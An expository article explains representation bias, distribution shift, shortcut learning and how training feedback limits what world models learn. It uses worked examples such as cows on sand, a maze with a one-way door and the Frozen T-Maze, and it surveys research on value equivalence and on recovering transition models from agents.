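# Representation bias and distribution shift in learned predictive models

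## What it means for a model to misrepresent its environment

A predictive model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the moves of a game so far, and returns a guess about something its makers want to know. A training procedure, not a programmer, finds the rule that leads from input to guess. It uses feedback on how good the guesses were to adjust the model's numerical settings (its weights) so that later guesses are better. The feedback may be a label that a person attached to a photograph, the error in a forecast, a reward in a game, or a human rating. Most often, a formula called the loss turns each mistake into a number, and training reduces the average loss over the training examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats that average as a stand-in for the loss over the whole population,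 which nobody can collect in full.

Prediction loss depends only on a model's predictions. Two internal rules that make the same predictions on the training examples therefore get the same loss, whether or not either reflects how the environment works.

The environment is whatever produces the inputs, and its state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the discs and whose turn it is. Two games can reach the same state through different moves, and the same continuations are then legal in both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe the relation between inputs and states as a mapping φ, where two inputs x and x′ have the same state when φ(x) = φ(x′). One input may not be enough to determine the state. For example, a still photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which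 way it is swinging.

Before making a prediction, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which are the activity of its internal units. The pattern of activity for a given input is the model's representation of that input. Machine-learning researchers mean only this by "representation", but philosophers require more. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain pattern appears whenever there is a dog, and also when there is a horse in bad light. Correlation can't determine whether the pattern represents dogs and is wrong about some horses, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is right in both cases. One influential answer is to look at how the rest of the system uses the pattern, which is a good reason to test how a model uses its activity as well as what an observer can infer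 from it.

### One shared account, or many

If two laboratories each train a good model on different data, the training feedback might lead both models to the same representation of the environment, one that any good learner would share. Or each model might form a representation peculiar to its own task, data and architecture (the layout of its units and connections). If good performance requires the shared representation, a high score is decent evidence that a model represents its environment correctly. Otherwise, someone has to examine the model's internals to find out.

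Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for a shared account in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their main argument is that each task rules out some representations, so few remain for a model that must do many tasks. They also expect larger models to come closer to the best available solution and to favour simple solutions more strongly. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks also resembled each other more. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely. They measured resemblance by listing an item's nearest neighbours according to each model and counting the overlap. Between language and vision models the score reached 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so about one neighbour in six coincided. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or mostly disagreement. They also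 restrict the claim to models built for many tasks, and grant that a special-purpose system may do well with shortcuts.

Some of the reported convergence is an artefact of measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Measures that compare the whole pattern of activity at once give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this false score grows with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the pairing between items many times, which destroys any real relation, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data yield. After this correction, the global convergence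 largely disappeared. Image models and text models still matched, to a degree, in which items they represented as similar, but not in how far apart they placed them. There is also no consensus yet on what the representations would be converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

Two networks can behave identically but represent concepts differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel by pixel. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary training with that picture as the target. The picture covers every input the networks can take, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Yet the trained network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them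 with others, which the evolved network had largely avoided. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, the evolved network was far better at varying the underlying concepts. These are toy networks that draw one picture each, and how much of this carries over to large models is an open question.

Vafa and colleagues give a less artificial example. They trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it forecast orbits accurately even in solar systems absent from its training data. But when they trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces, its force predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between slices of the data. More than one rule can fit the same orbits, and the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt in such cases is called its inductive bias. Every learner has one. According to the no-free-lunch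 theorem, no learner outperforms another when averaged over all functions that could have produced the data, so a learner can only do better on some functions by doing worse on others.

The shared account seems partial at best, and the argument for it applies much more to general models than to narrow ones. Even if models agreed, that would not show they were accurate, because two models trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake.

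### Three faults that look alike

People say that a model "has the wrong picture of the world" when they may mean any of three things.

A model's representation is unfaithful if it merges different states, separates identical ones, or predicts their changes wrongly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives a strict test of faithfulness for models that predict how their environment responds to actions. The test first requires that f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}, where z_t is the representation at time t, a_t is the action and f̂ is the model's learned rule of change. This means that the predicted next representation must match the encoding of the state the environment actually reaches. The test also requires that only equal states have equal representations, so a model fails if it gives a pendulum the same z whether it is swinging left or right. This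 definition allows a model to represent the same state in different ways, but Vafa and colleagues count that as a failure. For example, a model fails by their standard if it treats two routes to the same Othello position differently, because only the position matters.

A feature is any property that can be computed from the input, such as an object's shape. A representation bias is a mismatch between how strongly a feature shows in a model's activity and how much the model's computation depends on it. A misreading is a fault in a single answer, which contradicts or ignores the evidence in the input because the model relied on something else.

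A model can give good answers even when its representation is unfaithful. The orbit model is one example. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found others among agents that earned high rewards in simple control tasks while their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Such models need not have representation bias. If a model has merged two states completely, the difference between them neither appears in its activity nor affects its computation, so its activity and computation match.

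Representation bias can occur even in a model that makes no mistakes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one, both perfectly on new data. The easy feature nevertheless accounts for over 50% of the variance in the network's activity, and the hard one for about 5%. Someone looking at that activity could wrongly conclude that the hard feature matters little.

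A model can also misread its input when its representation holds the right evidence. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is shown a red traffic light and answers "green". Either the model never encoded that the light was red, or it did but didn't use that information to answer. These failures can't be distinguished from the answer alone, and they have different remedies. The first calls for better encoding of the image, and the second for better use of what the model has already encoded. In two small open models that answer questions about images, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% and 70.0% of errors, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

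A model that misreads its environment also has a representation bias if its activity strongly represents the evidence it doesn't use. But misreading can occur on its own. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels mostly by the scenery will label a cow on sand "camel". Its activity represents the animal's shape weakly, and its answers also depend on the shape only weakly, so nothing is merged or mismatched.

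### When the data change

Whether a reliance on scenery does any harm depends on the photographs that come next. Let p(x, y) be the probability that input x occurs together with label y. A distribution shift is a difference between p(x, y) in training and p(x, y) in use. The probability splits in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves:

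- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same, as when psychiatrists revise their diagnostic criteria and the same patient gets a different diagnosis.

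The terms for these shifts are not used consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradict each other. They reserve the term for problems where the input causes the label, and reserve label shift (which they call prior probability shift) for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They also list cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change at once, which they considered impossible to solve. Any method must assume that something stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the labels "cat" and "dog" being swapped overnight: the inputs would look exactly as before, so no method could detect the change from them.

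*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists sub-population shift alongside the other three kinds. In this shift, the data consist of several groups, and only the proportions of the groups change.

### The background and the shape

Back to the cows and camels, now with numbers. Half the training photographs show cows and half show camels. In 95% of them the background agrees with the label: grass for cows, sand for camels. The animal's shape, as far as the model can make it out, gives the right answer 90% of the time. Assume that the two cues go wrong independently of each other. Then out of 1,000 photographs:

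| Which cue gives the right answer | Background agrees 95% of the time | Background agrees 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 855 | 450 |
| Background only | 95 | 50 |
| Shape only | 45 | 450 |
| Neither | 5 | 50 |
| Score of a model that reads the background | 95% | 50% |
| Score of a model that reads the shape | 90% | 90% |

In training, the background reader makes 50 mistakes per thousand photographs and the shape reader makes 100, so the feedback favours the background reader. A learner that combined the two cues would do no better. The cues disagree on 140 photographs per thousand, and the background is right on 95 of those, about 68%. The best available policy is therefore to follow the background whenever they conflict, which again scores 95%. Shape can change such a learner's confidence but never its answer. The optimisation has worked correctly, since the learner does what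 the feedback rewards.

In a new region where cows and camels graze on both kinds of ground, the background agrees with the label only 50% of the time. A classifier that relies on the background drops to 50% accuracy, which is chance, while one that relies on shape stays at 90%. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, given the core feature, still carries information about the label during training but carries none in use. Here the core feature is shape and the background is spurious. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature has learned a shortcut.

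This is a sub-population shift, because the photographs within each group stay the same and only the ratio of matching to clashing backgrounds changes, from 95:5 to 50:50. Whether it is also a covariate shift depends on what the input x includes. If x is the whole photograph, and a careful person could always name the animal, then p(y | x) does not change and this is a covariate shift. If x is only the two cues, it is not a covariate shift, because p(y | x) changes. When both cues indicate a cow, the photograph shows a cow 99.4% of the time in training and 90% of the time afterwards.

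The standard safeguard, a held-out test set, does not catch this problem. Before training, developers set aside a random part of their photographs, and testing on these does expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out photographs come from the same source, so the background agrees with the label in 95% of them too. A model that relies on the background scores about 95% and one that relies on shape scores about 90%, so developers who choose by score will pick the model that fails when the background stops matching the label. Collecting more held-out photographs from the same source makes the estimated scores more precise but does not change which model scores higher.

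To reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue, a test has to break the pairing between the cue and the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow instructions, distinguishes in-distribution tests, which keep the pairs of task and visual cue that occurred in training, from out-of-distribution tests, which cross them so that following the cue means doing the wrong task. In the animal example, the crossed pairs are cows on sand and camels on grass. About 50 in every thousand held-out photographs show these pairs, and a model that relies on the background gets all of them wrong, but the pattern is visible only if someone suspects the background and sorts the photographs by it. If animal and background had matched in 100% of the training photographs, the held-out set would contain no crossed pairs.

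In this example, the model with the higher held-out score is the wrong one to choose. If shape and background were equally reliable in training, though, two models that relied on different cues would get the same held-out score, and chance differences in training could determine which one the developer ended up with. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes these two cases. Identically trained models should all show the same defect if the score conflicts with the wanted behaviour, but they can behave quite differently in use if several behaviours earn the same score.

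Before looking at a real model's test scores, an evaluator considers what the feedback could have taught it, whether its own actions have narrowed its data, and which of several useful cues training will favour. Next, the evaluator tests which evidence the model's answers depend on, then examines its internal activity and any environment model it has learned. The last steps are to measure the effect of a change in the data and then to repair the model.

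## Working out which facts the training feedback cannot teach

Training corrects a model's mistakes only when those mistakes affect the feedback. Before running any experiment, an evaluator can pick two states that the model should distinguish and ask whether the difference between them would ever have changed a label, a prediction error, a reward or a rating. If not, the model could have treated the two states as the same without doing worse in training, so good training performance is not evidence that it distinguishes them.

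A difference that has no effect now may have one later. A model that only reports a pendulum's current angle can ignore which way it is swinging, but a model that forecasts the angle a moment later also needs the direction.

### What a single goal leaves open

Theorists have taken this check furthest in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the environment's transition model, and an agent that knew them could work out the consequences of any plan. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

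Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full amount, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards, including any reward for being in s. The Q-value of an action is the expected value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

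Many agents learn Q-values directly and take the action with the highest value. Researchers call these agents model-free because they have no separate component that predicts the next state.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to show what Q-values can leave undetermined. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, a square d steps from the goal has value γ^d. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a one-way door opens onto either square A or square B, each three steps from the goal. Both squares have value 0.9³ = 0.729, so the door has the same Q-value whichever square lies behind it. Perfect Q-values therefore determine whether the door is worth using but not where it leads.

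If we add a second goal one step from A and five steps from B, then for this goal A has value 0.9 and B has value 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that learns accurate Q-values for both goals must now assign a different value to the door depending on whether it leads to A or B. Training on the second goal therefore teaches the agent where the door leads, which training on the first goal alone could not.

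### The case for leaving facts out

An agent that pursues only the first goal loses nothing by confusing A with B. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model should leave out such facts if its only use is to plan for that goal. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the standard step for calculating values. It starts from a guess v at the value of every state and produces a new guess for a policy π:

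T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that the policy picks in s, r is the reward, S′ is the state that follows and E is the average over what might happen. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that puts A behind the door and one that puts B there are value equivalent for the first goal's values, but not for the second's.

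Researchers usually train environment models to predict next states as accurately as possible, regardless of how the predictions will be used. A model with limited capacity must then trade off errors across all its predictions. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best such trade-off can get the relevant values wrong even when a model of the same size could get them exactly right. They compared this kind of training with training value-equivalent models, which aim to get those values right, on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when model capacity was most restricted.

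The more policies and functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) numbers in the transition model undetermined. This bound reaches zero, leaving only the true model, when the policies cover every action and there are as many independent functions as states.

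Adding policies alone does not have this effect if the reward stays the same. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider models that only have to give the right value for each policy. Even if a model does this for every possible policy, it can still be wrong about anything that never affects the reward, such as which way the clouds move in the background of a driving game. They also prove that the best policy according to any of these models is also the best in the real environment, so the errors are harmless for that one task.

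In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) also let the agent ignore facts that matter only slightly. They describe an environment made of many sub-environments that all respond to the same actions, where the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. An agent with limited capacity does best to learn the first few and ignore the rest. Researchers still build on value equivalence. For example, *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method that learns from recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent when they have the same value for the current goal.

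The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and action choices, but not the next screen or board. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then tested how well each learned model predicted the rewards that a given policy would earn. The predictions got worse the more the policy differed from those that had gathered the training data, and they were generally too inaccurate for evaluating policies. These errors do less harm in MuZero partly because its search favours actions that its learned policy rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those. So a model like this can lack both facts that its objective never required and facts that it would need for policies the agent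 has not practised.

### Why a general agent has to know more

Conant and Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but their theorem shows less than that. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Virgo and colleagues prove more broadly that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but these beliefs may also be trivial.

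Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a much more demanding result. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the full state. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach s, then take action a", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

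The proof shows how to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. To find p, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, a researcher offers the agent two tasks and lets it pursue either. In both, the agent goes to s 100 times and takes action a each time. It completes the first task if the action leads to s′ at most r times, and the second if the action does so more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the tasks.

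The second task is easier when r is small and the first when r is large, so an optimal agent switches from the second to the first when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 30 if p is 0.3. By raising r from 0 and noting where the agent switches, the researcher recovers p to within about one part in 100. The agent never has to state a probability, but it needs information about p to choose well.

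An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate P̂ is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.0068 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if its performance guarantee holds over long enough sequences. But the bound is weak for rare transitions. If a transition has probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee without having learned rare transitions, which are often the ones a safety evaluator cares about.

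The result does not hold for agents that only pursue immediate goals. To reach a given state on the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. It makes the same choice whether its two actions work 90% and 80% of the time, or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

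They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance is enough for the procedure to work in a small environment, but the experiment does not show whether the same holds in a large one.

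The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with it. Even a complete transition model leaves some causal facts undetermined. If two parts of the state change together, an agent can be optimal for every goal without learning which influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment requires this knowledge, so an agent that is good at new goals may still do badly after a distribution shift.

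### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the agent can choose at random, the procedure looks for the point where one choice becomes more likely than the other. This only works if δ is below 1/2, because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could toss a coin between the two tasks and reveal nothing. Below that threshold, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

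Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between reaching s′ on r trials in a row, which has probability p^r, and avoiding it on k trials in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.3 > 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), but prefers three failures in a row to one success (0.7³ = 0.343 > 0.3). From these two choices, we can infer that p lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. With more such comparisons, the error falls in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the original bound.

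The second assumption is that the agent sees the full state. The theorem still holds without it, even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can complete a goal by moving at random for as long as it takes, and may never be able to tell that it has done so. The only decision that takes skill is the first one, where the agent has to know which task is more likely to succeed.

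Cifuentes concedes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less. Practical training usually meets both conditions, because the feedback depends on what a person or sensor can observe and time is limited. I would therefore not use this extension to argue that a robot with a camera must represent states its camera cannot distinguish.

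### Reading the transition model out of the Q-values

The procedures above need an agent that accepts long, artificial goals. Researchers have also tried to recover the transition model from the values that ordinary training produces. *World Value Functions* (2022) did this for an agent with values for many goals, and found that planning with the recovered model early in training was harmful because the values were still wrong. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, showed that a fully trained agent's values encode the transitions, provided that those values are enough to identify the next state.

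Letcher and colleagues work out when that condition holds. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they are consistent with the environment. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the model is consistent with those values. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards, but no further data from the environment.

For a given state and action, every goal supplies one equation: the probabilities of the next states, weighted by their values for that goal, must add up to the Q-value. Put the values in a table M with a row for each goal and a column for each state, the unknown probabilities in a list P, and the Q-values in a list Q. The equations then become

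MP = Q.

In the maze, suppose that the door might also open onto a third square, C, which is three steps from both goals. The table M is then:

| | Square A | Square B | Square C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for goal 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Value for goal 2 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.729 |

If the door always leads to the same square, its two Q-values match exactly one column, which identifies the square. Two goals are too few to tell where it leads if it can lead to different squares at random. For example, a door that leads to A 44.8% of the time and to B otherwise has a Q-value of 0.729 for both goals, the same as a door that always leads to C.

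The rank of M is the number of its rows that supply independent information. When the rank equals the number of states, only one transition model fits the Q-values. When it is lower, as it is here, many can fit, and P-learning converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀,

where M⁺ is a generalised inverse of M, I is the identity matrix and P₀ is the researcher's starting guess. The second term is whatever part of the guess the Q-values never corrected. An evaluator who extracts a sensible-looking model from an agent with too few goals may therefore be looking partly at their own assumptions. Repeating the extraction from several starting guesses would expose this.

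Letcher and colleagues prove different conditions for different environments:

- If every action has a fixed result, M only needs to have no two columns alike. A single goal achieves this for almost every possible choice of rewards. The maze's plain goal, which pays 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, is an exception whenever two squares are equally far from it.
- If actions can have random results, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Making every state a goal in turn is enough for almost every discount factor.
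- If an action can lead to at most N states and the researcher knows which, N − 1 suitably varied goals are enough. If the researcher doesn't know which, 2N − 1 are.

Adding discount factors or policies cannot generally make up for having too few goals. For any number of states that is four or more, some environments cannot be identified with any single reward, even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. This agrees with the finding on proper value equivalence that a model can predict every policy's value correctly and still be wrong about the environment.

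Errors in the Q-values also cause errors in the probabilities calculated from them, and these can be larger. With only A and B behind the door, the probability of A is (Q₂ − 0.590) / 0.310, where Q₂ is the door's Q-value for the second goal. An error of 0.01 in Q₂ shifts that probability by about 0.03. The shift is larger when the two states are closer in value.

### How few goals were enough in practice

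Letcher and colleagues tested the conditions in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells. They judged each extracted model by using it to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Result of an action | Training goals | Plans for unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The chosen direction half the time, otherwise a turn to the left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
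| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results depend on some help from the researchers. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to each cell's reward so that no two cells looked alike, so the agent was not learning from a plain goal like the one in the maze. In the windy version, they built into the extraction procedure the fact that an action could only lead to a neighbouring cell or leave the agent in place, which cut the unknown probabilities for each action from 68 to 5. The teleporting result is the most encouraging because the procedure worked with 20 goals instead of the 68 that the theorem requires. However, most cells in that version still behave predictably, which probably makes it easier than a fully random environment.

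Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints and continuously varying states. The agent trained on only four goal positions for the fingertip, far fewer than the theory requires. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Part of that accuracy may come from the method, because the extracted model initially predicts that the arm will stay close to where it is, and the arm moves little in one step.

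The planning results are harder to dismiss. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. No training goal had rewarded reaching a velocity, but velocity still affected the rewards because it determines where the fingertip goes next.

A second experiment used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment. This is good evidence that training on different goals can produce similar models, but it also means the two models shared most of their errors.

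In Reacher, the agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. All the agents trained on the same task with the same four goals, so the correlation does not support comparing agents across tasks. For example, a perfect score on the one-goal maze would not show whether an agent had learned where the door leads.

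### Which kinds of training permit an unfaithful representation

Value equivalence describes which facts an agent may ignore when its tasks are narrow, and the theorems on general agents describe which of those facts it needs once its tasks are broad.

| Training | What the model can still get wrong |
|---|---|
| One goal with a plain reward | Anything that never affects that reward, including which of two equally good states an action leads to |
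| One reward, with many policies or discount factors | Often the same facts |
| Many goals, all immediate | The transition probabilities |
| Long sequences of goals, with a limit on failures | Rare transitions, and which of two simultaneous changes causes the other |
| Goals that give every state a different set of values, in a deterministic environment | No transitions, if the Q-values are accurate enough |
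| As many independent goals as states, in a random environment | No transitions, if the Q-values are exact |

The number of tasks matters less than whether they separate the states in question. Four position goals taught the Reacher agent about velocity. A model trained on a thousand driving goals would still not learn how clouds move if no goal depended on them. The same applies to other kinds of feedback. A game model that only has to produce one legal move can group positions that allow the same moves, even if the games would then continue differently.

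Even the strictest training in the table rules out only some faults. It prevents a model from merging states that need different predictions, but a network can still represent one state in two ways and give the right answer for both. The guarantees also assume a level of competence that real agents only approximate, so an evaluator still has to run the agent's internal predictions forward and compare them with what the environment does.

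A training signal can pass the check and still lead a model to learn the wrong rule. The labels on the cow and camel photographs distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on sand, but training on them still favours a model that relies on the background.

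## Checking whether the model's own actions have narrowed its data

The classifier in the cow and camel example had no influence on which photographs it saw, but an agent that learns by acting affects which data it gets. Once it settles on one way of doing its task, it keeps meeting the same situations, and two facts that vary independently in the environment can become perfectly correlated in its data. The agent can then stop tracking one of them without losing any reward.

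*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term "policy confounding" for cases where an agent's own policy creates a correlation between observations and rewards. The correlation disappears when something pushes the agent off its usual path.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a signal, either green or purple, only at the start. It can remember earlier observations. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, and reaching the other gives −1. Each step also gives −0.1, so the agent should take a short route.

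Suppose the agent has learned to take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location now reveals what the signal was, so it can forget the signal along the way and still reach the right goal every time. Trips along the upper route after a purple signal, the maze's equivalent of cows on sand, no longer appear in its data because the agent stopped making them as it got good at the task.

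Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's experience. They then tested the agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which slides the agent from one route to the other. After slipping, an agent that remembers a green signal can still head for the green goal, but one that goes by location heads for the purple goal. The trained agents' scores dropped on the ice because they could no longer choose the correct goal. Every position the ice put them in was also reachable in the original maze, where an agent can cross between the routes by itself.

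During training, the agents' scores on the icy maze first rose along with their ordinary scores, then fell as they committed to particular routes. The same happened in two other small environments. So the version of an agent with the best training score may perform worse than an earlier version when it leaves its usual path.

### Sufficient under one policy only

A state representation sorts states into groups, and Φ(s) is the group that contains state s. The representation is sufficient for the whole task if knowing the group is as good as knowing the state for predicting the reward R and the next group:

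R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a),

for every state s and action a. A π-Markov representation only has to satisfy these equations for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the maze, the signal and the location together are sufficient for the whole task. Location alone is sufficient after the first step, but only under a policy that ties each route to a signal. This resembles value equivalence for a single policy, except that nobody chose the policy in advance.

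An agent following the learned policy always earns +1 when it walks to the green goal. If an experimenter places the agent there instead, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

The problem can arise without memory. In an environment called Diversion, the agent can always see which row and column it is in, but its best route never enters the bottom row. It can therefore learn to ignore which row it is in, and it goes wrong when a diversion sign forces it downwards.

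More varied data helped agents perform well in altered environments. DQN, a method that learns from a store of past experience, performed well in both the original and altered environments when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the latest 10,000, DQN's score on the icy maze declined because recent trips along the same routes filled the store. Making 10% of its actions random prevented this decline without enlarging the store. PPO also performed well on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices.

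Random actions were not always enough, though. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. In training it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to choose actions by its location instead of by whether it has the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why added noise did not reliably break this habit: even an agent that picks the right action only 80% of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits to the last square before the door.

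### The advantage function as a partial remedy

Suau also argues that a standard piece of the training procedure gives some protection. Methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. They can measure this by the Q-value or by the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value the agent expects at that point. If the agent only represents the group Φ(s), the expected value is an average over all the states in the group, and the advantage works out as

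A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of the agent's visits to the group in which it is in state s and takes action a, and Q̃ is the average Q-value over the rest of those visits. Common combinations therefore get small advantages, and rare ones get large advantages.

Suppose the Key2Door agent represents only its location. On the last square before the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, however good the policy is. The advantages change as the policy improves:

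| Probability of taking the best action | How often the agent has the key on this square | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Q-values reinforce moving right by the same amount on every visit with the key. With advantages, those visits soon have almost no effect, while a visit without the key strongly discourages moving right. But this correction only happens when there is a visit without the key, and at the bottom of the table those make up fewer than one in a thousand visits.

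In experiments on the same three environments, agents trained with Q-values did well only on their usual paths, while agents trained with advantages also did well off them. Suau also flipped the signal in the maze agents' memory and measured how much their action probabilities changed. After 100,000 training steps, the flip had little effect on the agent trained with Q-values except at the start of the maze, but it affected the agent trained with advantages throughout. That agent had also kept using a variety of routes, so more varied data may explain some of its robustness.

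The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments failed even though they also used advantages. Most PPO software rescales advantages within each batch, which removes their benefit, and agents again failed off their usual paths when this rescaling was switched on. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developers configured the method. The evidence comes from three toy environments built to expose the problem, and Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a correct representation.

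### Environment models trained on expert behaviour

Someone else's actions can also narrow a model's data. Developers often train world models, which predict what will happen after a given action, on recordings of an expert doing a task. If the expert always takes action π(s) in state s, the model can ignore the action in its input and predict the result of π(s) without making any errors on the recordings. But it will be useless for planning, which requires predicting the results of other actions.

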